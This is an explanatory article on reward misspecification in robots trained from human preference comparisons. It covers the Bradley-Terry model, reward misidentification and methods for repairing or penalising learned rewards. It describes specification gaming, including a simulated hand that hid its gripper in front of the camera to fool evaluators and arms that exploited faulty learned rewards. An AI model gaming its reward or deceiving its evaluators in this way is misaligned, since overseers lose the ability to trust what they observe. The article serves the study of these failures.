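# Reward misspecification and specification gaming in robots that learn from human preference comparisons

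## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains a robot using a person's comparisons of its behaviour. The person watches pairs of runs and says which run in each pair is better. From these answers, a computer estimates a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, and the robot trains to make that number as high as it can. Researchers use the method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write down what makes it good. However, the estimated reward function can agree with the person's answers and still be wrong, so a robot trained on it may score very well while behaving badly by that person's standard.

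### A delivery robot and its reward

A robot that carries parcels across a campus can serve as an example, and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar one in its experiments. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position, its speed, the ground under its wheels) and takes an action, such as turning left or driving on. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning, the usual family of methods for finding a policy, has the robot try actions and collect reward at each step, then adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over the run. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the task, so if it leaves out the flower beds, nothing in the training keeps the robot off them.

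In the simplest model the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) is a list of features, which are measured properties of the trajectory, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Take two features, the length of the route and the length of the part that crosses grass, both in tens of metres. Suppose the owner's true weights are −0.3 for length and −0.8 for grass. Route A runs for 120 metres on pavement, so its return is −0.3 × 12 = −3.6. Route B is a short cut of 80 metres, 30 of them on grass, and its return is −0.3 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = −4.8. The owner should prefer A. (Tung and colleagues also count later steps slightly less than earlier ones, which the example ignores.)

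### Why ask for comparisons

An engineer could instead choose the weights by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where this works badly, because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people who want the task done. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had set up a linear reward and then changed the weights or features by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way fits the situations the engineer had in mind, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that it may produce the wrong behaviour when the robot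 meets a new type of terrain.

A robot can also infer the reward from a person's demonstration of the task. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) notes that robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, and that people have habits that do not match what they want. Some drivers would like an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Asking for a numerical score does not help much either. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) note that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's action. Ranking two behaviours is often easier than demonstrating an ideal one, and it needs no skill at the controls.

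The drawback of comparisons is that they provide less information than demonstrations. A demonstration shows an action for every state along the way, whereas a comparison shows only which of two whole trajectories the person preferred, without showing why.

### From two returns to a probability

People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the standard model treats an answer as a noisy choice. It comes from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

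P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

For the two routes above, exp(−3.6) is about 0.0273 and exp(−4.8) about 0.0082, so the model's probability that the owner chooses the paved route is 0.0273 / 0.0355, or about 0.77. This probability depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95 for the route with the higher return. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

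The same answer can also fit a different reward. An owner who likes long drives and doesn't mind grass might have weights of +0.3 for length and 0 for grass. The returns are then 3.6 and 2.4. The difference is still 1.2 and the probability still 0.77, so the answer "A" supports both sets of weights equally. Only a different pair of routes can distinguish them, and a later section proves that some environments contain no such pair. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, state that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. In their example, a robot arm should pick up a large box. If every question shows a large red box beside a small blue one, the answers are equally consistent with a preference for red boxes and a preference for large ones.

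### Two ways to learn from the answers

With a handful of weights, the robot can keep a belief, meaning a probability distribution over all the weights the person might have. Each answer changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w)

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it. Suppose the robot considers only two possible owners, equally likely at first. One is the owner with weights −0.3 and −0.8, and the other has weights −0.3 and −0.1 and barely minds grass. The first would choose route A with probability 0.77, and the second with probability 0.29. After one answer of "A", the probability of the owner who dislikes grass rises from 0.50 to 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.29), or 0.73. A real belief covers a continuous range of weights and has no simple shape, so Tung and colleagues represent it with a large sample of weight vectors, which they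 redraw after each answer. They also limit the weight vector's length to at most 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the trajectories.

The alternative is a neural network that takes in what the robot observes and does at each step and puts out a reward. The network's parameters, θ, may number in the thousands or millions, and nobody has to list the features. Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded answers are most probable, that is, for the maximum of

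L(θ) = the product, over all answers, of exp(R_θ(preferred)) / (exp(R_θ(preferred)) + exp(R_θ(rejected)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the network's total for each trajectory in place of the weighted sum. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

The choice between the two methods is largely a trade-off between flexibility and a measure of uncertainty. A belief records how unsure the robot still is, so the robot can pick the next question by its information gain, the expected fall in that uncertainty. But Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and that a network trained in the usual way gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues got a rough measure by training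 three networks on different samples of the answers and looking at where they disagreed.

### The loop

Learning starts with a preference query, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, these were clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not be compared, and pairs that could not be compared were dropped. The computer records the answer and uses it to update the reward, either by Bayes' rule or by training the network further. The robot then optimises its policy against the new reward, and the resulting behaviour supplies clips for the next round of queries.

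This can work with few answers. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies learned from 700 human answers performed close to those trained on the true reward, which the task designers had set in advance. With 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward. The questions are a greater burden with physical robots, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the need for frequent human answers as a significant bottleneck there.

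Tung and colleagues instead ask a fixed number of questions first and optimise the behaviour afterwards. Some newer methods, according to *OHP-RL* (2026), train the policy directly on the comparisons, which leaves no explicit reward function to inspect. The order of the steps can matter a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues took all their comparisons from the beginning of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

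### What it means for a reward to be wrong

A reward, whether written or learned, is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that changes which behaviour is best. Small errors in the weights often don't change the best behaviour. If the delivery robot learns a weight of −0.7 for grass and the owner's weight is −0.8, it will mostly take the same routes as it would with the owner's weight.

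In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm can make gaming worse because it may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

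Reward misidentification is a narrower problem, and harder for the engineer to detect. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the term for a learned reward that accurately predicts held-out comparisons (those set aside to test it) but produces poor behaviour when a robot optimises it. Suppose that every paved route on the owner's campus is longer than the short cut across the grass, and that the owner always picks the paved one. A reward that favours only length will then predict every answer, including those the engineer kept back for the test, but a robot that trains on it will drive round the block until its time runs out. The usual check, measuring the model's accuracy on fresh data of the same kind, does not reveal the problem.

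### Four places where error can enter

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the method's difficulties by its three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward and optimising the policy. For robots, it is useful to divide reward fitting in two, because a reward can go wrong when it lacks the right features or when the right comparisons are missing, and these problems have different remedies.

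The person's answer may itself be misleading. People get tired or hurry, and sometimes the clip does not show what they need to see. Even a careful person may have no good answer. In one task from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one run the arm might grab the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula and drop the toast. Annotators asked which run is better overall have to combine hygiene and success into one vote, and they will not always weigh the two the same way. When Torne and colleagues let people name their own criteria instead, 295 pairs of trajectories produced 41 distinct labels, though some were presumably different words for the same thing.

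A robot can learn only the preferences its features can express, no matter how many comparisons people answer. If the delivery robot doesn't measure noise, no choice of weights can express an owner's wish for quiet, and the learning will attribute the effect of noise to whatever feature happens to vary with it. Adding features is also risky, since Tien and colleagues found that features irrelevant to the true reward made misidentification worse when they happened to correlate with the answers.

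Coverage is the range of situations and behaviours that the comparisons include. Hwang and colleagues tested its effect with simulated cubes, in a version of the box problem. During training the larger cube always had the same colour, and a program answered every question in favour of the larger cube, so human error played no part. On a picking task, the learned reward ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly, but only 54 per cent, close to chance, when the experimenters swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, as one would expect if the reward had mostly learned colour. In a setup that trained on two tasks together, increasing the number of questions of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the ordinary method only marginally. Attaching a stated reason to each answer ("the cube is larger") raised accuracy on the picking task with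 swapped colours from 60 to 82 per cent in that setup. A program also supplied the reasons, so the result is little evidence of how well people's own explanations would work.

Optimisation turns these errors into behaviour. Comparisons test a learned reward only on trajectories that already exist, while the optimiser searches through everything the robot can do for the highest reward. The search therefore tends to end up at behaviour that the learned reward overrates. Tien and colleagues observed that optimising a misidentified reward drove the policy away from the situations in the training data, towards behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true one. A policy can also be bad because the reinforcement learning failed. To tell the two causes apart, Tien and colleagues trained a second policy on the true reward and scored both policies with the learned one. If the learned reward ranks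 the bad policy above the good one, the optimiser worked and the fault lies in the reward.

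## Two early cases: an arm that flipped a brick and a hand that seemed to grasp

Krakovna and colleagues' collection of specification gaming examples includes two simulated robots from 2017. One was an arm that had to stack bricks, with a reward written by hand by engineers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory. The other was a hand that had to grasp an object, with a reward learned from people's comparisons. Both earned reward without doing the task. Learning algorithms have improved a great deal since then, so these cases aren't evidence of what robots can do now. But their rewards went wrong at different points, and more comparisons would have corrected one error much more easily than the other.

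### The brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second brick nearby. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 simulator steps. The obvious reward is 1 for each step when one brick sits on the other and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing with that reward, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never stacks a brick by chance, so there was no reward to learn from.

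Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded the arm for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. In one version, the arm received 0.125 per step for having its fingers at the first brick, 0.25 for having grasped it and 1 for having stacked it. Their reward function counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because they reasoned that this is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

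At one stage of the design, the computer tested whether the arm had grasped the brick by measuring the height of a single point on the brick's bottom face. This was the wrong point, because the arm could also raise it high enough to pass the test by turning the brick over. The arm then collected the grasping reward while the brick lay on the table. The choice looks sensible for an upright brick, whose bottom face lies on the table and has a height of zero until something lifts it.

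The arm received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face passed a height threshold, although Krakovna and colleagues write that it was rewarded for the height of that face, which sounds as if more height meant more reward. Putting the upside-down brick on top of the other one would have raised the bottom face further, but it would have taken much more work for the same grasping reward.

The reward amounts help show what went wrong. Suppose the arm flips the brick in 2 seconds, or 40 steps. At 0.25 per step, it collects 27.5 over the remaining 110 steps. An arm that needs 50 steps to stack the bricks collects 1 on each of the remaining 100 steps, so at least 100 in total. Popov and colleagues do not give the exact reward in use when the flip appeared. If it resembled the published one, stacking still earned the most reward, and the arm had settled on a behavior that was easier to find.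 Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification here too. That seems right for the grasping reward on its own, which a flip satisfied just as well as a lift did. It is less clear for the whole task, since a better algorithm might have got past the flip and learned to stack.

Two other versions of the reward also failed. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that they add reward for each gain on a fixed measure of progress and subtract the same amount when that progress is lost. The finished stack is also hard to describe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would require the red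 brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. An engineer who pictures only upright bricks has no reason to include the first condition.

Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to stack by adding rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second. They also got it to stack without these shaping rewards, by starting each attempt somewhere along a successful run by an already trained controller, so that even clumsy movement sometimes finished the stack. With only the 1-or-0 reward, every arm they trained this way learned the task within a million steps, the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. This method needs a person or a program that can already do at least part of the task.

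### The hand

The grasping hand came out of the project that also produced the backflips, but Christiano and colleagues do not describe it in their paper. The first-hand account is two sentences and an animation in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The post shows that this can happen, but not how often, and it does not give the number of comparisons the robot had received or the number of evaluators the false grasp misled.

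The answers were wrong because a single camera doesn't record distance. A gripper between the camera and the object covers the object whether it is touching it or hovering well in front of it. The people who judged the clips could have made this mistake without being careless. For their other simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen and to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Someone who followed similar instructions here would have chosen the apparent grasp.

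This kind of error harms learning more than random mistakes do. Random mistakes, which the Bradley-Terry formula allows for, go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many answers. A misleading camera angle produces the same mistake every time, and the computer cannot distinguish it from a preference using the answers alone. A reward network that receives the exact positions of the gripper and the object has enough information to separate the two behaviours, but training on these answers does not teach it to do so.

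Christiano and colleagues also encountered limits on what evaluators could see in other tasks. The standard rewards for their simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. They removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque, so the robots could not learn the penalty from human comparisons. In the pendulum task, they warned contractors to expect many clips in which the pendulum was off the side of the screen. In the video game Q\*bert, the player trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. They suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to judge.

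OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge the depth that the camera had left out. This fix did not change the learning algorithm or the question evaluators were asked.

### More comparisons from the same camera

The evaluators might have corrected the hand if they had kept answering. The experiment that produced the endless Pong rally offers some support for this, because all of its comparisons came from early in training. In their normal robotics runs, Christiano and colleagues collect a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest throughout training, at a falling rate. They explain the rally by saying that a policy reaches new situations as it learns, and early clips don't cover those situations. They conclude that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

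In that experiment, however, a program compared the clips and always chose the one with the higher true reward. Its answers were correct, but none covered the later situations. With the hand, the evaluators could still have misjudged the critical behaviour however often they saw it.

Suppose a real grasp and an apparent one look identical on screen. People asked to choose between them will pick each about half the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns an even split into equal returns. People will prefer either one to a clip in which the gripper is nowhere near the object. After a hundred comparisons, the estimated difference in return between the real and the apparent grasp is still rough. After ten thousand, it is very close to zero with little statistical uncertainty, even though the real grasp should have a higher return.

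The optimiser then favours whichever behaviour is easier. As an invented example, suppose the learned reward is 1 for each step that looks like a grasp, and an attempt lasts 100 steps. Moving in front of the camera takes 20 steps and always works, so it earns 80. A real grasp takes 60 steps and succeeds seven times in ten, so it earns 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average. The false grasp earns more even if no evaluator ever prefers it to the real one.

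More clips from the same camera would help only if some of them showed whether the gripper was holding the object. A clip in which the gripper rises and the object stays on the table would show that it wasn't, but short clips may end before that happens. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more useful per clip but less useful per frame. A second camera at the side would probably have been the simplest remedy, but like the white lines, it requires someone to notice first that the grasp is false.

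The brick is a different matter. The arm exploited a formula, and an engineer who read the height test closely enough could find the mistake and correct it. Comparisons would have exposed it too, because anybody watching can see that an upside-down brick on a table is not in the gripper. The hand exploited what its judges could see, and there was no faulty line of code to find. (A learned reward can also fail when every answer is correct, as happened with the assistive arms in the next section.)

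### Repairing the formula instead of replacing it

If people can see what is wrong with a hand-written reward, their comparisons can be used on that reward directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the engineer's formula and learn only a correction to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

Here g is a neural network that outputs a number for each transition (a state, an action and the next state). Its output starts at zero. The hope is that the formula is right in most situations, so g has less to learn than a network that must learn the whole reward.

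In each round, the computer trains a policy on the current repaired reward and records some trajectories from it and from a reference policy. The reference policy might come from simple rules or a few human demonstrations and need not be very good. A person compares trajectories from the two policies, and the computer fits g to all the answers so far. Each round therefore tests the behaviour that the reward currently favours, where an exploited error should show up.

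Fitting g involves a choice that the answers leave open. Suppose the brick arm's flip scores 27.5, and a clumsy reference run that holds the brick up for ten steps scores 2.5. The person prefers the clumsy run. The computer can reconcile the reward with this answer by adding 30 to the clumsy run or by taking 30 off the flip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards the second option with two penalties:

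loss = error in predicting the answers
+ λ₁ × average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs that the formula ranked correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs that it ranked wrongly

Here g(A) is the total correction along trajectory A, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty discourages changes where the formula already agreed with the person. The second discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. This suits formulas that overrate bad behaviour, which is the usual pattern in specification gaming. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so enough answers can still raise a reward that was too low.

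They tested the method in four simulations, none with a robot arm, where earlier researchers had shown that a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Simulation | Hand-written reward | Behaviour it produced | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cars joining a motorway | Average speed of all vehicles | The cars blocked the slip road, so nobody could merge | 361 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Mainly the cost of treatment | Costs fell at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
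| Pandemic lockdown rules | Health and the economy, but not political cost | Strict lockdowns continued when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Watering tomatoes on a small grid | Tomatoes that look watered | The agent stayed at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than any competing method in three of the four simulations. In the traffic simulation, they only equalled the approach of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a reward from scratch. By the end, the policies trained on repaired rewards matched or beat every competitor and outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations. These results came from three runs per method. With nine runs, the advantage over each competitor was statistically significant at some point in every simulation except traffic, and no competitor was significantly better once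 the comparisons had begun.

The tomato grid is simple enough to show why the other methods struggled. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that starts from scratch had learned to reward every step onto a tomato's square, although only the first visit waters the plant, and its policy stayed at one tomato. *Residual Reward Models*, which also adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, compared only trajectories from its own policy. Those all headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more of the three tomatoes on the way. The correction kept raising the reward around that route, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid. The reference policy supplies trajectories that contrast with the agent's own. Even a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the default, so the reference policy seems to help by visiting different situations rather than by doing the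 task well.

Without the penalties, the reward for whatever the reference policy did went up, and the agent began to copy that policy instead of looking for the remaining tomatoes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report limits to their method. When they replaced the hand-written reward with a random one in the tomato grid, the repair no longer reached near-optimal behaviour, so the hand-written reward has to contain some information about the task. In the insulin simulation, policies trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair process eventually got worse, which suggests that the reward still contained errors they could exploit. The repair can also stop too soon. Once the new policy is better than the reference policy and the reward formula also ranks it higher, the preference answers lead to no further changes, even if a third behaviour would be better than both.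 They prove that a policy which has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes error-free answers and several other idealised conditions.

The number of questions is a practical obstacle. In the pandemic simulation, each round pairs 79 trajectories from one policy with 79 from the other and asks about every pair. That is 6,241 comparisons of whole lockdown histories, about seven times as many as the backflips took in total. Expert answers on this scale would have cost too much, so a program answered all the questions. It made some random errors. In the tomato grid, making them slightly more frequent did no harm, but performance fell when the noise setting doubled. At that setting, the program's accuracy on a pair it used to judge correctly 90 per cent of the time falls to 75 per cent.

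Nobody tested the kind of error that the false grasp produced. The program calculated its answers from the true reward, so they accounted for which tomatoes were dry. A person viewing the grid under the sprinkler's effect would see watered tomatoes everywhere and would presumably prefer the agent that stayed at the sprinkler. The hand-written reward would also be higher for that agent, so the first penalty would discourage the computer from correcting the person's mistake.

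## Assistive arms whose learned rewards passed the test and failed in use

In experiments first posted in 2022, Tien and colleagues looked for reward misidentification in simulated arms on three tasks. In the reaching task, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. The feeding and itch-scratching tasks come from Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that help people with everyday care. The feeding arm carries small balls of food on a spoon to a seated person's mouth. The scratching arm holds a tool, and *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) describes its task as scratching a spot on the person's right arm without pressing too hard.

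A program, rather than people, labelled the preferences by comparing the returns of two runs and choosing the higher, with each task's built-in reward serving as the true reward. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), the feeding task rewards food in the mouth and penalises distance from the mouth, spilt food, fast movement and excessive force. The main results therefore concern what a network learns from correct labels, not how well people would have labelled the runs.

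### 52,326 comparisons of 324 runs

To get both good and bad runs, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and made it act at random at six rates, from never to always. They recorded 324 runs and compared every pair, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. A neural network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these comparisons. Its input included every quantity needed to compute the true reward. Another 60 runs supplied 1,770 pairs for the test.

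They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps of reinforcement learning. The success rates are averages over three repetitions.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

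In feeding, which looks the least bad of the three tasks, the arm trained on the learned reward had an average true return of −27, compared with 129 for the arm trained on the true reward. Yet it scored higher on the learned reward, with 277 against 124. The same reversal occurred in the other two tasks, so reinforcement learning had found behaviour that scored well on the learned reward.

The number of comparisons makes the data look more varied than they were. Going from 40 runs to 324 gives about 8 times as many runs but 67 times as many comparisons. If hardly any runs show the spoon behind the person's head, comparing every pair of runs adds little information about that position.

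### The spoon behind the head

The error in feeding came from a feature that did matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Suppose y is that position in centimetres along a line from front to back, with the mouth at 0, so that y is negative in front of the face and positive behind the mouth. The distance part of a correct reward is −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. A simpler rule would reward y itself.

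Both rules give −30 for a spoon 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, −5 at 5 centimetres and 0 at the mouth. They therefore predict the same answer for any comparison between two runs that stay in front of the face. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, so the signed distance predicted the answers about as well as the absolute distance did.

The rules differ once the spoon passes the mouth. At 20 centimetres behind it, the correct rule gives −20 and the simpler one gives +20. Tien and colleagues examined how the learned reward changed with each input and found that it kept rising with y at a nearly constant rate, whereas a correct reward would start to fall once the spoon passed the mouth. The robot trained on this reward by reinforcement learning moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it. The test pairs could not reveal this error because their runs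 came from the same expert as the training runs, with the same kind of random actions.

### The arm that learned to spin

The reaching arm folded itself up and spun very fast. The learned reward had correctly ranked a test run with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but the folded arm in that test was not spinning nearly as fast.

In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average. The network learned a small positive weight for speed, although the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands. At ordinary speeds, the mistake made little difference. In an invented example, the learned reward adds 0.02 per unit of speed. A normal movement at speed 5 gains 0.1 per step, too little to make up for missing the target. Spinning at speed 200 gains 4 per step, which can outweigh everything else. The training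 data included no such speeds, so the comparisons provided no evidence of where the extra reward should stop.

The same reward had other errors. It increased with the arm's distance from the target along one axis, and it rewarded turning force at one joint instead of penalising it.

The scratching arm turned its last section in circles while it kept the tool near the itch. Its learned reward gave too much weight to the commands for two of its joints and, like the feeding arm's, confused signed and absolute distance. A scratch also counts only if the tool touches the person's arm, moves far enough from its previous point of contact and presses no harder than a set limit. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not get the arm to scratch successfully. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.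 This helped because the network no longer had to learn this combination of conditions, but an engineer had to know what counted as a scratch and write a test for it.

### Irrelevant, noisy and missing information

Eight of the reaching arm's thirteen inputs, including its joint angles and speeds, had no effect on the true reward. Removing them drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were added back. In the feeding task, removing the irrelevant inputs did not help, because the error lay in how the network used a necessary input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

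A larger network was no general remedy either. With the full set of comparisons, feeding improved steadily as the network grew, but reaching improved and then got worse again. (These were small networks trained on one task each, unlike the robot reward models trained on large video collections in the next section.)

Tien and colleagues tested noisy answers by programming several kinds of imperfect user. One chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. This changed fewer than 3 per cent of the answers, yet the policies became far worse while test accuracy stayed high. Another user gave no wrong answers but skipped any pair in which both runs were poor, which harmed the policies to a similar degree. Some rewards that correctly predicted 99.5 per cent of the answers in the validation set (held-out data used during training) led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5 per cent.

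Random errors may well cancel out over many answers for the kinds of run that the comparisons cover, but they can still damage the policy. Small changes in what the network learns from those runs can become large differences in unfamiliar situations, and the optimiser steers the policy towards those situations. In one set of tests, adding more noisy comparisons made the policy worse even though the share of wrong answers stayed the same.

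Hidden information had the largest effect on feeding. When the reward network could not observe the food, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilt the food on the way. The 97 per cent is higher than the 60 per cent in the table, apparently because this test used a larger reward network. This suggests that those comparisons did not make the feeding error inevitable.

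An arm trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food. The simulator still counted the food when it calculated the reward, so the arm could learn to hold the spoon steady. The reward network, however, needed information about the food to evaluate the result. The preferences it was trained on took the food into account, but it had to predict them from joint angles and motor commands. In the false grasp, by contrast, the people giving the preferences lacked the necessary view.

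### Close on the training data, wrong afterwards

Tien and colleagues also measured the rewards with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. Because the result depends on the states and actions used, they calculated it once on the training data and once on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning.

In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect answers, at distances of 0.136 and 0.165. The order reversed on the behaviour produced by reinforcement learning, where the distances were 0.164 for the noisy reward and 0.130 for the other. These gaps are small, and the figures are averages over three repetitions. A comparison of two network sizes shows the same reversal, with a wider gap at the end. The larger network was slightly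 closer to the true reward on the training data, at 0.210 against 0.233, but clearly further from it on the behaviour from reinforcement learning, at 0.707 against 0.598.

The reversal did not occur when the food was hidden. The reward learned without information about the food was about 0.68 from the true reward on the training data, compared with 0.165 for the reward learned with it, so the problem was detectable from the distance before any policy was trained. An engineer with a real robot could not make this check, because calculating the distance requires the true reward.

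### A case where more data corrected the reward

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. More comparisons largely corrected the learned reward. With 780 comparisons, it gave a bad policy a higher return than the expert, 1,608 against 1,101. With 7,140, the two returns were about equal, and with 52,326, the expert's was much higher, 816 against 191.

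The policy trained on that last reward still performed poorly, succeeding 33 per cent of the time against the expert's 86. Because the reward ranked the expert above this policy, Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to reinforcement learning and expect longer training with better settings to fix it.

More data also helped in feeding, where success rose from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent as the data grew. Success in scratching never rose above about 1 per cent. In reaching, success rose from 4 to 10 per cent, but the average true return fell from −13 to −43 while test accuracy went up. HalfCheetah was easier because one input nearly determines its reward, so the network only had to find that input.

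### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

The trouble may start when the robot leaves its training data, so Tien and colleagues tested a penalty for leaving it. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the states and actions in the training data from those that appeared during reinforcement learning. They used its output to estimate how far a policy had moved from the training data, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped, and performance got worse.

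Because the discriminator stayed fixed while the policy changed, training could exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward network. It could favour behaviour that the discriminator wrongly scored as familiar, just as it favoured behaviour that the reward network overrated.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had more success by training the discriminator again and again alongside the policy. They start from a base policy whose behaviour is acceptable, and penalise the new policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. They also prove a bound on the result:

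gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. The correlation between the learned and true rewards on the base policy's behaviour is r, and χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. If r is 0.9, the learned reward rises by 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63. If χ² is 10 instead, the bound is −0.42, so the true reward may fall. The proof does not cover a policy that goes somewhere the base policy never goes.

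Laidlaw and colleagues tested similar penalties in five settings, including the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulations from the previous section. In all five, optimising without a penalty produced a policy worse than the base policy, while optimising with the best penalty produced a better one. In the insulin simulation, the true return was −72,600 for the base policy, −599,000 without a penalty and −47,600 with the best penalty. A penalty that only kept each dose close to the base policy's did not help there, because the effects of slightly smaller doses add up to a large change in blood sugar over time.

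This suggests that the failed penalty on the arms was a poor version of a workable idea, but nobody has shown that the better version would have stopped the spoon. None of the five settings was a robot arm, and only one, a language model, used a reward learned from preferences. The reported results also use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and an engineer would not know the true reward.

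### Fifty rounds of new comparisons

Another natural remedy is to collect comparisons that include the bad behaviour once it appears. Tien and colleagues recorded ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier runs, and added the resulting preferences to the data. They then trained the reward and the policy further, and repeated the process fifty times. The first round alone would have added 3,285 comparisons if it began with 324 runs. The learned reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

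This result is puzzling, because comparing a run that puts the spoon behind the head with a successful feeding run should give direct evidence against the faulty reward. Tien and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps each round of further training was too short to undo what the network had learned, or perhaps the policy began exploiting a new error in the reward as soon as the old one was gone.

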